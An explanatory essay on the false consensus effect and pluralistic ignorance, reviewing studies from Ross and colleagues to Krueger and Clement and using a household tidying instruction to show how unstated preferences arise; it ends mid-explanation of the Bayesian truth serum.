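# False Consensus and Pluralistic Ignorance in Beliefs about Common Sense

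## Two ways of misjudging what other people think

The false consensus effect and pluralistic ignorance are two patterns that psychologists find when they ask people how many others agree with them. Most of the research concerns politics, morals and student life, but the same misjudgements could matter in a small request for help at home. Suppose a man asks a visiting friend to tidy the kitchen. His rule is that nothing stays on the worktop, not even the toaster. To him that is what "tidy" means, so he doesn't mention it. The friend washes up, wipes around the toaster and considers the job done, but when the man comes home, the kitchen looks half tidied to him.

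Whether the friend should have known depends on whether the toaster rule is common sense. A judgement is common sense in a group when nearly everyone holds it and nearly everyone knows that the others hold it. "Tidying includes the dirty plates" probably meets both conditions in most households, but the toaster rule probably fails the first. A judgement can also meet the first condition and fail the second, if nearly everyone holds it but believes that few others do.

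The second condition concerns second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what other people believe or prefer. The man prefers a bare worktop, and his belief that everybody likes one is a second-order belief. Such a belief is always about a particular set of people, called the reference group, even if the person has never thought about who is in it. If the man has his parents and sister in mind when he thinks "everyone puts the toaster away", he may be right about them and still wrong about his friend.

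How accurately people judge others depends heavily on which group they are judging. In *Misperceptions About Others*, Bursztyn and Yang (2022) reviewed 81 papers on what people believe about the opinions, behaviour or characteristics of others, and found much larger errors about groups the respondents did not belong to. According to a summary of the review from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, respondents overwhelmingly thought that members of their own group were like themselves and that outsiders were the opposite. Nobody can check a claim like "most people would want this" without knowing which group it refers to.

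### One comparison needs the truth and the other does not

Research on pluralistic ignorance and false consensus goes back to one book. In *Students' Attitudes* (1931), Katz and Allport used the term "pluralistic ignorance" for a community's ignorance of what its members actually feel and think. In the same passage, they described students who supported their own attitudes by believing that most of their group shared them. Their data came from a 1926 questionnaire at Syracuse University. Ross, Greene and House gave the second idea its present name in *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), and their experiments with Stanford students started a separate body of research.

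In the false consensus effect, people who hold a view give higher estimates of how common it is than people who don't hold it. In pluralistic ignorance, a group is wrong about its own members' private views, typically because members underestimate how many of them hold a view. Miller's 2023 review, *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, describes false consensus as a correlation between people's own positions and their estimates of others' positions, and pluralistic ignorance as a gap between group members' actual positions and their estimates of the group's position. A researcher can therefore find false consensus by comparing estimates from people who do and don't hold the view, without knowing how many people actually hold it, but needs that figure to find pluralistic ignorance.

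An invented example shows both misjudgments in one set of answers. Of 100 people, 70 hold some view, and all 100 estimate what percentage of the group holds it. Those who hold the view estimate 60% on average, and those who don't estimate 45%.

The 15-point difference between the estimates of holders and non-holders is the false consensus effect. The average estimate over all 100 people is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 45 = 55.5%, which is 14.5 points below the true 70%, and that shortfall is pluralistic ignorance. The holders show the false consensus effect even though they *underestimate* their own support by ten points. Popular accounts often describe the effect as thinking that more people agree with you than really do, which would exclude these holders. Ross and colleagues wrote that the word "relative" was critical to their thesis, and that a man who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers knows that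 few of his peers would join him. To show the effect, he only has to think the choice less unusual than other people do.

Changing the estimates while keeping the true share at 70% produces every combination:

| Pattern | Holders' estimate | Non-holders' estimate | Difference | Average of all 100 | Error of the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 55.5% | −14.5 points |
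| False consensus only | 74.5% | 59.5% | 15 points | 70% | 0 |
| Pluralistic ignorance only | 55.5% | 55.5% | 0 | 55.5% | −14.5 points |
| Neither | 70% | 70% | 0 | 70% | 0 |

A little algebra shows how the two combine in the mind of somebody who holds the view. Write *p* for the true share, *h* for the holders' average estimate and *n* for the non-holders'. The false consensus effect is *h* − *n*, and the group's error is *ph* + (1 − *p*)*n* − *p*. Rearranging gives the holders' own error:

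*h* − *p* = group's error + (1 − *p*) × false consensus effect

In the example, the holders' error is −14.5 + 0.3 × 15 = −10. When nearly everyone holds a view, the multiplier (1 − *p*) is close to zero, so the holders' error is almost the same as the whole group's. The multiplier approaches one as the view becomes rarer, adding more of the false consensus effect to the holders' error.

The two patterns also occur together in real answers. In one story, Ross and colleagues asked students to choose between writing a term paper alone and writing it in a team. Of the 80 students who read it, 80% said they would write alone. These students estimated on average that 67.4% of their peers would also write alone, while the students who preferred teams put that share at 45.9%, a false consensus effect of 21.5 points. Weighted by the number of students in each group, the average estimate is 63.1%,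 which is about 17 points too low if the 80 students are representative of the "peers" in the question. Ross and colleagues were studying the false consensus effect and did not discuss this underestimate.

Surveys on climate change show a similar mix of the two errors. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, polled 3,653 adults in 11 countries and found that people underestimated how many of their compatriots believe in human-caused climate change, by between 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. They also describe a 2013 Australian survey in which respondents vastly overestimated how many Australians thought that climate change was not happening, and sceptics overestimated it most. The general overestimate is pluralistic ignorance, and the sceptics' additional overestimate is false consensus. On a wider scale, Bursztyn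 and Yang found that people's errors about others tend to be in one direction and that their estimates correlate with their own attitudes. However, their collection includes beliefs about outsiders and about facts such as incomes, so not every one-sided error in it counts as pluralistic ignorance.

Miller argues that the first pattern does not produce the second, because individual leanings cancel out across the group. They cancel exactly only if the group is evenly split. If each of the 70 holders guesses ten points above the true figure and each of the 30 non-holders guesses ten points below it, the average guess is 74%, slightly too high. Equal leaning on both sides thus makes a group *over*estimate its majority view. A shortfall like the one in the example needs either a minority that leans much more than the majority or some separate cause.

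Geiger and colleagues point out that people generally overestimate small proportions and underestimate large ones, so some of the 14.5-point shortfall might have appeared whatever the question was about. This explanation is hard to rule out, but the social explanations are more interesting. People may see an unrepresentative sample of their group, or they may hide what they think and take everybody else's behaviour at face value.

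The false consensus effect can be reasonable. A person's own view is a small piece of evidence about what other people think, so people who hold a view and people who don't have different evidence, and their estimates of how common the view is should differ somewhat.

A third pattern that is easy to confuse with these is false uniqueness, the tendency to think one's good qualities are rarer than they are, as when most drivers consider themselves more skilful than the average driver. It runs in the opposite direction from false consensus, in which people overestimate how many others share their views. It also differs from pluralistic ignorance, which is a group's mistake about where its members stand, because it is a flattering belief about oneself. A man who thinks that hardly anybody keeps a kitchen as clean as he does may be showing false uniqueness, and he can also think, without contradiction,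 that everybody agrees about toasters.

### What each error could do to an instruction

The man in the kitchen is an instruction-giver, a person who tells a human or artificial agent what to do. His toaster rule is an unstated requirement, a condition that the result must meet but the instruction does not mention. The two patterns suggest two ways a requirement might go unstated, but both are hypotheses. Ross and colleagues asked subjects for percentages and for ratings of other people's character, and Katz and Allport gave out a questionnaire. Neither team observed people giving instructions to see what they left out.

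The first hypothesis is that people leave a rare preference unmentioned because they think it is common. On this account, the man thinks everybody clears the worktop, so mentioning it would seem as unnecessary as telling his friend to use water for the washing-up. This requires that he hold an uncommon preference, overestimate how common it is, and leave it out *because* of that estimate. Research on false consensus bears on the second step, but supports it less than one might expect. Suppose 10% of people hold a preference, and the group's average estimate is correct. A false consensus effect of 15 points brings the holders' average estimate to 23.5%. An effect of 30 points, roughly what Ross and colleagues found when they asked students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board, brings it to 37%. Neither estimate is high enough to make the preference seem obvious. Some individuals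 would still answer 95%, and the man may be thinking only of his family. But a false consensus effect of ordinary size would not by itself make a rare household rule look universal to the typical person who follows it, and the man may have kept quiet for another reason, such as never having thought about the rule.

The second hypothesis is the opposite of the first. It holds that people don't mention a common preference because each thinks it is odd. Suppose most people would rather a helper did not rearrange their cupboards, but each suspects that they are just being fussy. Each then says only "tidy the kitchen", and comes home to find the cupboards rearranged. Miller describes a classroom with the same structure. Confused students keep their hands down for fear of asking something stupid, and each concludes from the other lowered hands that everyone else has understood the lecture. Something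 similar could happen with household requests, since people who never hear anyone ask for the cupboards to be left alone have little reason to think that anyone else minds.

Kitts (2003), in *Egocentric Bias or Information Management?*, studied a partly similar case in five vegetarian housing cooperatives. Members who broke the house norms hid this from everyone but their confidants, and members generally overestimated how strongly the others supported those norms. Their silence protected existing rules and did not concern requests to a helper. Whether people trim their instructions for the same reason is an open question.

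A helper cannot diagnose either pluralistic ignorance or false consensus from what one bare instruction leaves unsaid. Miller stresses that only a group can have pluralistic ignorance. One person who underestimates how many people share their preference is just mistaken, and it takes many people's answers to show that the mistake is general. The false consensus effect shows up only in a comparison between people who hold a view and people who don't.

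With many instruction-givers, though, the hypotheses lead to opposite predictions. A researcher could ask people who hold a preference how common they think it is, then record whether they mention it when giving an instruction. If people omit what they think is obvious, those who give the highest estimates should mention the preference least, whereas if people suppress what they think is odd, those who give the lowest estimates should mention it least. If both happen, people should most readily mention preferences that seem neither obvious nor odd to them because they believe those preferences are moderately common.

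## How to measure whether people overestimate agreement with themselves

To measure the false consensus effect, a researcher asks people a question with two possible answers, such as whether the toaster belongs in the cupboard once the kitchen is tidy. Each person answers and estimates what percentage of a named reference group would give the same answer. The researcher then compares the average estimates of the people who gave each answer.

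Ross and colleagues applied this procedure in four studies at Stanford. In the first, 320 students each read one of four stories (80 per story), estimated what their peers would do, and then said what they would do themselves. In one story, a shopper praises a supermarket to a stranger, who then reveals that a crew has filmed the remark and asks permission to use it in a commercial. In another, a driver caught speeding gets a ticket full of wrong details and can either pay the $20 fine by mail or contest it in court. The other two were the term-paper story and one about a referendum on spending for space exploration.

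Two further studies used the sandwich board. In one, 104 students read about a hypothetical request from an experimenter to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sign that said either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent", and said whether they would agree. In the other, an experimenter actually made the request to 80 students, who ticked a box to agree or refuse before giving their estimates. The table shows one option from each situation.

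| Option | Students who chose it | Their average estimate | Estimate by the other camp | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Let the supermarket use the film | 66% | 75.6% | 57.3% | 18.3 points |
| Write the term paper alone | 80% | 67.4% | 45.9% | 21.5 points |
| Pay the speeding fine | 46% | 71.8% | 51.7% | 20.1 points |
| Vote to cut back the space programme | 40% | 47.9% | 39.0% | 8.9 points |
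| Wear the board (imagined request) | 52% | 61.4% | 30.4% | 31.0 points |
| Wear the board (real request) | 60% | 62.2% | 33.0% | 29.2 points |

The camps' estimates averaged 65.7% and 48.5% across the four stories, a difference of 17.2 points (F(1,312) = 49.1). The F statistic compares the variation between the camps with the variation within them, and would be around 1 if students' own choices were unrelated to their estimates. A value of 49.1 is very unlikely to arise by chance.

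The real request matters because agreeing to it put students to some trouble. The average effect was about as large as in the imagined version, but it was much larger for "Repent" (40.2 points) than for "Eat at Joe's" (17.5 points), with only 40 students per sign.

In the remaining study, another 80 students completed a checklist, sorting themselves into one of two categories on each of 35 items and estimating how many "college students in general" belonged to each category. One item, on whether President Nixon would leave office, became unusable while the study was running. On 32 of the other 34, students gave a higher estimate for a category if they belonged to it, as predicted, but only 17 differences were significant even at a lenient threshold (p < 0.10). Supporters of women's liberation thought 57.3% of students supported it, while the rest thought 33.4% did. Students who preferred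 brown bread thought 52.5% of students shared their preference, while those who preferred white bread thought 37.4% preferred brown. Ross and colleagues found no significant differences for everyday activities such as playing tennis or giving blood.

They also asked students to judge the kind of person who would make each choice. In the imagined sandwich-board study, students who said they would refuse drew much stronger conclusions about the personality of a wearer than of a refuser (169.6 against 109.2 on an index covering eight traits). Students who said they would wear the board drew almost equally strong conclusions about both (133.3 and 132.6). So people may think that a choice unlike their own is rarer and also reveals more about the person who makes it. The man in the kitchen, for example, could take a toaster on the worktop as a sign that his friend is careless.

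### How well the effect has held up

The basic result is well established. According to Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári in *False Consensus Effect*, a 1985 meta-analysis of the early research by Mullen and colleagues covered 115 tests from 23 studies. The average correlation between people's own position and their estimate of other people's positions was r = 0.31. If the two groups holding opposing positions are equally large, that corresponds to a gap of about 0.65 standard deviations between their average estimates.

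*Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) reran two of the Stanford stories in a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments on large samples. The supermarket story produced estimates of 69.2% and 43.4% with 7,205 participants, and the speeding ticket story produced 72.5% and 48.8% with 7,827. The gaps were 1.18 and 0.95 standard deviations, somewhat larger than the original 0.99 and 0.80, which is unusual. The same project also repeated an experiment in which people had predicted higher American sales for a phone called "P97" than for one called "P17", and that difference fell from 0.30 standard deviations to 0.04.

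Studies since 2020 mostly look for the effect in new settings instead of repeating the 1977 design. According to Simply Psychology's *False Consensus Effect*, Bunker and Varnum (2021) found a stronger effect among heavier social media users in samples of 493 and 364 people, though the link was weaker than laypeople expected. *Exploring motivated reasoning in polarization over the unfolding 2023 judicial reform* asked Israelis how many people supported and opposed their government's plan. Supporters estimated that 50.8% of people supported it, while opponents estimated 31.1%. This gap of almost 20 points is close to what Ross and colleagues found for most of their stories.

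To measure whether people overestimate agreement with themselves, estimates should be compared between people who endorsed and people who rejected the same statement. The recent paper *Reconstructing individual responses to direct questions* reports a gap of 1.2 standard deviations between the two groups' estimates, but it pools 27 statements, including ordinary ones that 70% endorsed and bizarre ones that only 13% did. People who can tell an ordinary statement from a bizarre one will give higher estimates for the statements they endorse, even if they never generalise from themselves, so the pooled gap is weaker evidence than it looks.

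### What each design choice changes

Either order of questions can inflate the measured effect. People who have just given their own answer may exaggerate its popularity in order to look normal. People who have just called an answer popular may claim it as their own, which would make the two groups' estimates differ even if nobody used their own view as a guide to others. Order made no relevant difference in the checklist study, where half the students categorised themselves first and the other half estimated first. However, Zubrod and colleagues report that Mullen and colleagues found, in the wider literature, that the effect varied with question order and with the number of choices people had to make, and that asking for estimates first and posing few choices would tend to maximise it. A researcher who wants a cautious figure should therefore ask for the person's own answer first, or randomise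 the order and check whether it affects the result.

The choice of reference group matters because checking estimates for accuracy requires data on that group, and the participants themselves are often a bad substitute. Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2013), in *False Consensus About False Consensus*, recruited 104 Americans online and asked them about the general population. Of the participants, 13% thought belief in God was necessary for being moral, compared with 53% in a national survey. If the sample had been used as the benchmark, an accurate estimate of 53% would have seemed 40 percentage points too high.

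Asking about groups defined by shared views raises a further problem, because a conservative who overestimates agreement among conservatives might still be right about the country as a whole. *A Replication of Stern, West, and Schmitt (2014) Indicates Less False Consensus*, a preregistered study of 1,005 people, found that liberals, moderates and conservatives all overestimated consensus within their own political group, conservatives most. The 2014 study had reported that liberals underestimated it.

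Galesic and colleagues mainly studied the wording of the percentage question. They randomly assigned people to estimate the share who have a characteristic, the share who lack it, or both shares, adding up to 100%. The format could reverse the result. For example, people who had lacked money for food in the past year gave lower estimates than others when asked how common this was, but their answers implied higher estimates when they were asked how many people had not had the problem.

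Their explanation is that people think through their acquaintances and fail to recall all the relevant ones. Let *s* be the percentage of a person's social circle with the characteristic, and *α* the fraction of relevant acquaintances who come to mind. The three formats then give these estimates of how common the characteristic is:

- asked who has it: *αs*
- asked who lacks it: 100 − *α*(100 − *s*)
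- asked for both: *s*, because the shortfalls cancel out

Suppose *α* is 0.8, and a characteristic occurs in 40% of the social circles of people who have it and 20% of the social circles of people who don't. If everyone estimates how many people have it, the two groups answer 32% and 16%, a gap of 16 points. If each group estimates only how many people are like themselves, those without the characteristic recall 64%, which implies that 36% have it, and the gap becomes −4 points. If each group estimates only the *other* group, the gap becomes 36 points. Asking both groups for both percentages, as Ross and colleagues did, recovers the 20-point difference between the circles. The model is simple, and Galesic and colleagues note some patterns it can't explain, but it gives a good reason never to ask each group only about itself.

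A yes/no question ("would most people do this?") loses much of the information that a percentage estimate gives. In the supermarket story, both camps' average estimates were above 50%, so if everyone had answered in line with their camp's average, all would have said yes and the 18-point effect would have disappeared. In the term-paper story, the averages fell on either side of 50%, so the same question would likewise have shown total disagreement. Percentage estimates are therefore better for detecting the effect, though yes/no answers are useful for measuring how many people believe they are in the majority.

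Many attitudes don't divide into two camps. For these, *Conservative bias, selective political exposure and truly false consensus beliefs* offers an alternative method. Participants in Germany estimated what share of the population was more critical of political asylum than they were, and what share was more open to it. The researchers compared the rank these estimates implied with each participant's actual rank in the sample. This method needs a sample that resembles the German population.

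People still overestimate agreement with themselves when they are paid for accuracy, even though payment gives them a reason to think harder and resist a flattering answer. In *The False Consensus Effect*, Engelmann and Strobel (2004) had students in Bonn decide whether their group of four would play a lottery. In one version, 32 students then guessed how many of the other three had chosen to play, with €5 for an exact answer, and their guesses leaned clearly towards their own choices. Information changed guesses more than payment did. All the students also guessed the choices of twelve people in other groups, for €15. When the computer first told them how many in their own group had chosen the lottery, the bias reversed in all but one of the groups. When they had to work this number out from their own winnings, the bias towards their own choices returned in every group.

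### Why people's own views colour their estimates

Ross and colleagues suggested several causes, the simplest being that people mostly meet others like themselves. Galesic and colleagues asked participants about both their social circles and the country, and the differences between the camps were strongly correlated across the two sets of answers (r = 0.89). This fits the explanation well, but participants described their own circles, and people who project their views onto a nation may also project them onto those they know. Luzsa and Mayr (2021) avoided this problem by manipulating what people saw. As Zubrod and colleagues describe the experiment, news feeds full of congenial opinions and "likes" led people to overestimate public support for their views, although those most interested in the topic were more sceptical of such cues.

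People may also overestimate agreement because their own view comes to mind first. Recalling it takes no effort, whereas imagining why somebody would refuse to sign the supermarket's form takes some. The Bonn experiment supports this account, since students relied on their own choice when they had to do a little work to find out what others had chosen, but not when the screen displayed those choices. Engelmann and Strobel concluded that the error came from how people process information, not from self-centredness.

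There is weaker evidence that people overestimate agreement because they want support. If they did so to justify themselves, the effect should be larger when they state their choice before estimating, but Mullen and colleagues found no sign of that. Simply Psychology adds that the effect also occurs for undesirable traits, which people have little reason to be proud of. In the Stanford checklist, students who were often depressed estimated that 55.1% of students were too, while the other students estimated 39.2%. This argument is less convincing because people may especially want company in their troubles. The Israeli study found a larger effect among people with extreme views and suggests that this may reflect motivation, but these people's friends may also be more likely to share their views. According to Simply Psychology, a 1987 review by Marks and Miller favoured the cognitive causes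 but concluded that no single mechanism explains every case.

The last cause is the most relevant to instructions. Two people can answer the same question differently because they understood it differently, and each then assumes everyone else understood it their way. For example, a student who imagines a friendly man with a clipboard outside the supermarket will sign and expect others to sign, while one who imagines a pushy man will refuse and expect others to refuse.

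Gilovich (1990), in *Differential construal and the false consensus effect*, tested whether the effect arises partly because people interpret the same question differently. The first of four studies found larger effects on items that left more room for interpretation. Those items could differ in other ways too, so the second study gave people either a general or a specific version of the same question. The general version produced the larger effect. The last two studies found that people who chose differently had also interpreted the options differently, and that when Gilovich led people to interpret the options the same way, they tended to make the same choice.

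Vagueness can't fully explain the gaps, because some precise items also produce large ones. Students who expected a woman on the Supreme Court within a decade estimated that 63.3% of students shared that expectation, while those who did not expect one estimated 34.6%. Vague questions are still a poor way to measure specific opinions. Everyone can say yes to "do most people like a tidy kitchen?" while some picture a worktop with a toaster on it and others picture one without.

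### Whether holders of a rare view think they are the majority

None of these gaps shows by itself that people with an unusual view think most people share it. *Correction to Footnote 9/10* (2017), a note on the University of Warwick's website, quotes Mullen and colleagues as saying that the false consensus hypothesis has "no direct bearing" on whether people overestimate the actual consensus. The effect is the difference between how common a view's holders think it is and how common everyone else thinks it is. With an effect of 17 points, the average in the four stories, holders estimate that more than 50% of people share their view only if everyone else's estimate is above 33%.

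The Stanford results contain both outcomes. Only 20% of the students wanted to write their term paper in a team, but on average they thought 54.1% of their peers would agree, which would have made them the majority. The other students also overestimated this share, putting it at 32.6%, and estimates of small shares are often too high whatever the subject. The 34% who refused to let the supermarket use the film thought 42.7% would refuse, so they overestimated their share but still knew they were in the minority. In four of the six situations in the table, the smaller camp's average estimate of its own share was above half. One of these was the term paper, and in the other three the smaller camp made up at least 40% of the students.

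The checklist comes closer to covering truly uncommon habits. Students who gave blood every year estimated that 22.6% of students did so, and those who didn't estimated 21.2%. Weekly tennis players thought 33% of students played as often as they did. The blood donors and tennis players thus thought they were in the minority. Ross and colleagues did not report how many students fell into each category, so readers can't tell from the paper whether the blood donors' estimate was too high or too low.

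Averages also hide differences between individuals. If ten people put their toaster away and their average estimate is that 30% of households do the same, all ten may have said 30%, or two may have said 95% and the rest about 14%. Only the two who said 95% would think the rule too obvious to mention. To find such people, a researcher has to count how many of those who hold the view gave estimates close to 100%.

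## When treating your own view as typical is a mistake

The gaps that Ross and colleagues found at Stanford do not by themselves show faulty reasoning. *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy* (Hoch, 1987) and a 1989 paper by the psychologist Robyn Dawes objected that people's own views are evidence about other people, so people with different views should give different estimates of how common those views are. To call the effect an error, a researcher has to show that the estimates differ by more than that evidence justifies.

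### How far apart the two camps should be

Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, set out Dawes's reasoning with an urn of 100 chips, each either blue or red. A person who considers all 101 possible mixtures equally likely (a "uniform prior") should guess that 50% of the chips are blue. Then the person draws one chip, and it is blue. It can't have come from the all-red urn, and it more probably came from a mostly blue urn than from a mostly red one. The mixture with 80 blue chips, for example, rises in probability from 0.0099 to 0.0158. Averaging over all the mixtures with their new probabilities gives 67% blue. In general, after *k* blue chips in *n* draws, the best estimate of the blue share is

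(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

People who know only their own answer have a sample of one. Someone who holds a view should therefore estimate that 2/3 of people hold it, and someone who doesn't should estimate 1/3, a gap of 33 points. The gaps in all six Stanford situations were smaller, although the real request to wear the "Repent" sign, taken alone, had a gap of 40.2 points.

But almost everyone knows more than their own answer. Suppose both people also know the answers of *n* others, *k* of whom hold the view. Counting themselves, the holder has seen *k* + 1 holders among *n* + 1 people, and the non-holder has seen *k*. Their estimates should be (*k* + 2)/(*n* + 3) and (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 3), so they should differ by 1/(*n* + 3), whatever the others answered.

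| Other people's answers known | Reasonable gap |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 33.3 points |
| 1 | 25.0 points |
| 3 | 16.7 points |
| 20 | 4.3 points |
| 100 | 1.0 point |

This makes some of the Stanford gaps easier to defend than others. Few students had ever seen anyone decide whether to wear a sandwich board, so a 30-point gap is defensible. Most had watched dozens of people choose bread, so the 15-point gap between those who preferred brown and those who preferred white is harder to defend.

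The uniform prior is used only for convenience. If *μ* is a person's average guess before consulting their own view, and *V* is the variance of the shares they consider possible, the reasonable gap is *V*/(*μ*(1 − *μ*)). With a uniform prior this is (1/12)/(1/4), which is again 1/3. People who are already sure that opinion is evenly split should hardly change their estimate after consulting their own view. People who are sure that nearly everyone agrees, but don't know on what, should conclude that nearly everyone agrees with them. For example, a native speaker who finds a sentence ungrammatical can reasonably expect other native speakers to find it ungrammatical too, because they seldom disagree about such things. The man in the kitchen would be right to generalise from himself if people agreed about household rules as much as they do about grammar. On this account, his mistake is to assume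 that they agree that much about the toaster.

Hoch found that whether people relied too much on their own attitudes depended on whose attitudes they were predicting. Participants predicted the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their average graduate school peer, or their own spouse. For each participant, Hoch worked out how much weight their own position deserved, given what else they knew about the target. Of those predicting consumers, 63% gave their own attitudes too much weight, compared with 16% for peers and 24% for spouses. Overall, 65% would have been more accurate if they had relied more on their own attitudes. Even some who already overestimated agreement could have gained from doing so, because they were bad at finding other information about the target and using it consistently.

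### Errors that follow people's own answers

Krueger and Clement accepted that people should generalise from themselves, and tested whether they do so too much. For each person, they took many questions, subtracted the true percentage of yes answers from the person's estimate, and correlated these errors with the person's own yes or no answers. They called a positive correlation a truly false consensus effect. People who use their own answers properly will still make errors, but the errors won't be systematically higher for the views they hold.

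In their example, 70% of film-goers like actor A, 70% like B, 30% like C and 30% like D. A woman likes A, B and C. If she estimates 80% for each of those three and 20% for D, her errors are +10, +10, +50 and −10, and their correlation with her tastes is 0.66. If she estimates 60% for each of the three and 40% for D, her errors are −10, −10, +30 and +10, and the correlation is −0.17. Both sets of estimates correlate perfectly with her tastes, but she projects those tastes onto others too strongly only in the first set.

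Krueger and Clement gave 122 students at Brown University 40 statements from a personality inventory, such as "I like poetry". The students said whether they agreed with each one and later estimated what percentage of people would. The average correlation between a student's own answers and the errors in their estimates was 0.16. That is small, but it was positive for about two thirds of the students even in the group that received no help.

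In the other groups, some students read an explanation of the bias and the direction of the usual error, with a request to be as accurate as they could. Some saw the true percentage after each estimate, and some had both. None of this reduced the bias. Seeing the true percentages cut the average error from about 22 points to about 19, because students learned to avoid extreme estimates, but they still leaned towards their own answers.

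The excess in percentage points can be estimated roughly from the published correlations and spreads. Students' estimates were about 14 points higher for statements they agreed with than for statements they rejected, while the true percentages were only about 6 points higher. A randomly chosen American adult would have been justified in estimating a difference of about 10 points on the same statements, so roughly half of the excess arises because Brown students are unusual Americans. Krueger and Clement had also left out statements that more than 80% or fewer than 20% of people agree with, where one's own answer is the best guide. The bias in their data is real, but a different choice of statements or reference group could have made it smaller.

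Some students' answers tracked majority opinion much better than others', and those students had good reason to generalise from themselves. But students with unusual answers generalised just as much (the correlation between typicality and generalising was 0.003), so the least typical students had the largest truly false consensus effect. They apparently didn't know that they were atypical, which is a problem for anyone who has to trust an instruction-giver's sense of what is normal.

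### What people do with other people's answers

In a second experiment, Krueger and Clement gave 97 students one statement, "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly", and told them how another student had answered. The stranger's answer is as informative as the student's own, so students told that the stranger had given the opposite answer should make about the same estimate of how many people agree, whichever answer they gave themselves. Yet those who agreed with the statement estimated 58.9%, and those who disagreed estimated 47.2%. Overall, a student's own answer shifted the final estimate by 21.2 points and the stranger's by 9.5. The students also expected the stranger's estimate to be biased towards the stranger's answer, by about the right amount, but still left their own estimates almost unchanged.

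A third experiment increased the number of strangers. After reading about the Stanford sandwich-board study, 222 students estimated how many people had agreed to wear the sign. They estimated again after imagining that they had met, by chance, one participant who had agreed, then three, then twenty. The gap between the estimates of students who would have worn the sign themselves and those who wouldn't have started at 19.8 points. After twenty strangers who had all agreed, it was still 14.9 points, when 4 or 5 would have been reasonable.

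The low estimates are at least as striking as the gap. With twenty out of twenty agreeing, the formula gives 96% for willing students and 91% for unwilling ones, but their actual estimates averaged 66.7% and 51.8%. Another 97 students, who imagined drawing twenty blue chips in a row, estimated 83.6% blue, which is also too low, but by much less. People seem to learn too little from samples in general and even less from samples of people. Or the students may have doubted the story, since it is hard to believe that twenty students in a row would agree to walk around in a sandwich board.

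Engelmann and Strobel (2001), in *The False Consensus Effect Disappears*, had people make real choices and paid them for accurately estimating what others chose. In each session, sixteen people chose between two options, such as taking their payment immediately or waiting a month for 10% more. In half of the rounds, they saw the choices of four randomly selected others before estimating those of the remaining eleven. Engelmann and Strobel counted an effect as truly false only if people gave their own choice more weight than that of a random person from the same population. In all five sessions, people gave their own choice less weight. Engelmann and Strobel could not detect a truly false effect in the rounds without this information, because people had only their own choice to go on, so those who chose differently were expected to give different estimates.

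The later lottery experiment in Bonn shows that this good behaviour is fragile. All four members of a group could know the same four choices, so players and non-players should have given the same estimate of how many of the twelve people outside the group had chosen to play. Averaged across the group results that Engelmann and Strobel report, players' estimates were 1.5 people lower than non-players' when the screen displayed the group's choices, but 3.7 higher when students had to work out the choices from their winnings.

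Under the benchmark, people who know only their own choice should differ by a third of twelve, or 4, which is very close to the 3.7 for students who had to work out the others' choices. These students thus behaved much as if they had no information about the others, and there is little sign that they noticed the information but preferred their own view. Most apparently never thought of working out the choices. As a group, they spent less time on the estimate than students who saw the choices on screen (59 seconds against 77). The deduction was easy, since ten of the eleven who mentioned using their group's choices had worked them out correctly.

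The gap of −1.5 arises because a player in a mixed group sees one fewer player among the other three than a non-player does. Students who ignored their own choice completely would have produced a gap of −2.4, so these students did count their own choice, but gave it less weight than the others' choices. As Engelmann and Strobel put it, "others are like me, but others are more like others than I am." Seeing the choices displayed did not make the students more accurate. Only 6 of 48 guessed the exact number, compared with 10 of 48 who had to work the choices out, probably because those who saw the choices read too much into three people.

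Krueger and Clement's students also saw the stranger's answer, so visibility can't be the whole reason these results differ. But Krueger and Clement's computer only pretended to look up an earlier participant, and students who suspected this were right to discount the answer. Their students also weren't paid for accuracy, and being hurt by scolding is more personal than playing a lottery. The Engelmann and Strobel experiments are probably the better guide to what people do with information they believe. Outside a laboratory, though, people aren't shown the kitchen rules of four random neighbours. They have to remember what other people's worktops looked like and realise that it matters, which is closer to the condition in which the bias returned.

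### Knowing one's friends and misjudging the country

People mostly remember their own circle. *A Sampling Model of Social Judgment* (Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp, 2018) proposes a model of how people use that circle to estimate how common a characteristic is in the whole country. In the model, people first set aside the acquaintances most similar to themselves, because they know their friends are not a fair sample. They then fail to recall some of the remaining acquaintances who have the characteristic.

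Suppose 60% of a country votes red. Because people mix more with those who vote as they do, 72% of a red voter's circle votes red, but only 42% of a blue voter's. The red voter sets aside the most similar tenth of the circle, all of them red, which leaves 62 red voters out of 90, or 69%. Recalling only nine tenths of those red voters lowers the estimate to 62%. The blue voter sets aside a tenth who are all blue, which leaves 42 red voters out of 90, and the same rate of recall gives an estimate of 42%. The two estimates differ by 20 points, although neither person has given their own vote special weight. If the circles are more mixed, with 63% red voters in the red voter's and 56% in the blue voter's, the same steps give 53% and 56%, so the blue voter's estimate is now the higher one.

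Data from a national sample in the Netherlands support the idea that people know their social circles well. Participants described ten characteristics, such as income, education and health problems, for both their circle and the whole population. Averaged over participants, the descriptions of circles correlated at 0.87 with the true national figures, while the direct estimates of the nation correlated at 0.57. Some of that advantage may come from averaging, since rich people's exaggerations of their friends' wealth and poor people's exaggerations of their friends' poverty cancel out. Still, Olsson, Galesic and Bruine de Bruin, in *Social Sampling for Judgments and Predictions of Societal Trends*, report that asking people about their circles predicted elections better than asking how they themselves would vote. Someone who wants to know how common a household rule is might do better to ask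 people what their friends do than what "most people" do.

The model also predicts a larger false consensus effect for characteristics on which friends resemble each other. Galesic and colleagues found this in both the United States (r = 0.50) and Germany (r = 0.61), though with only 50 participants and ten characteristics per country. In the German sample, the effect was reversed for eight of the ten characteristics, so people who had the characteristic thought it was less common than people without it did. This reversal is hard to explain if everyone automatically takes themselves as typical.

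### Putting the gap to use

The dependence of estimates on people's own views can also be useful. In 2004, the economist and psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring rule that rewards people for honest answers to questions whose answers nobody can check. Everyone gives their own answer and predicts how others will answer. Each answer then earns the score

log(actual share of the answer / geometric mean of its predicted shares)

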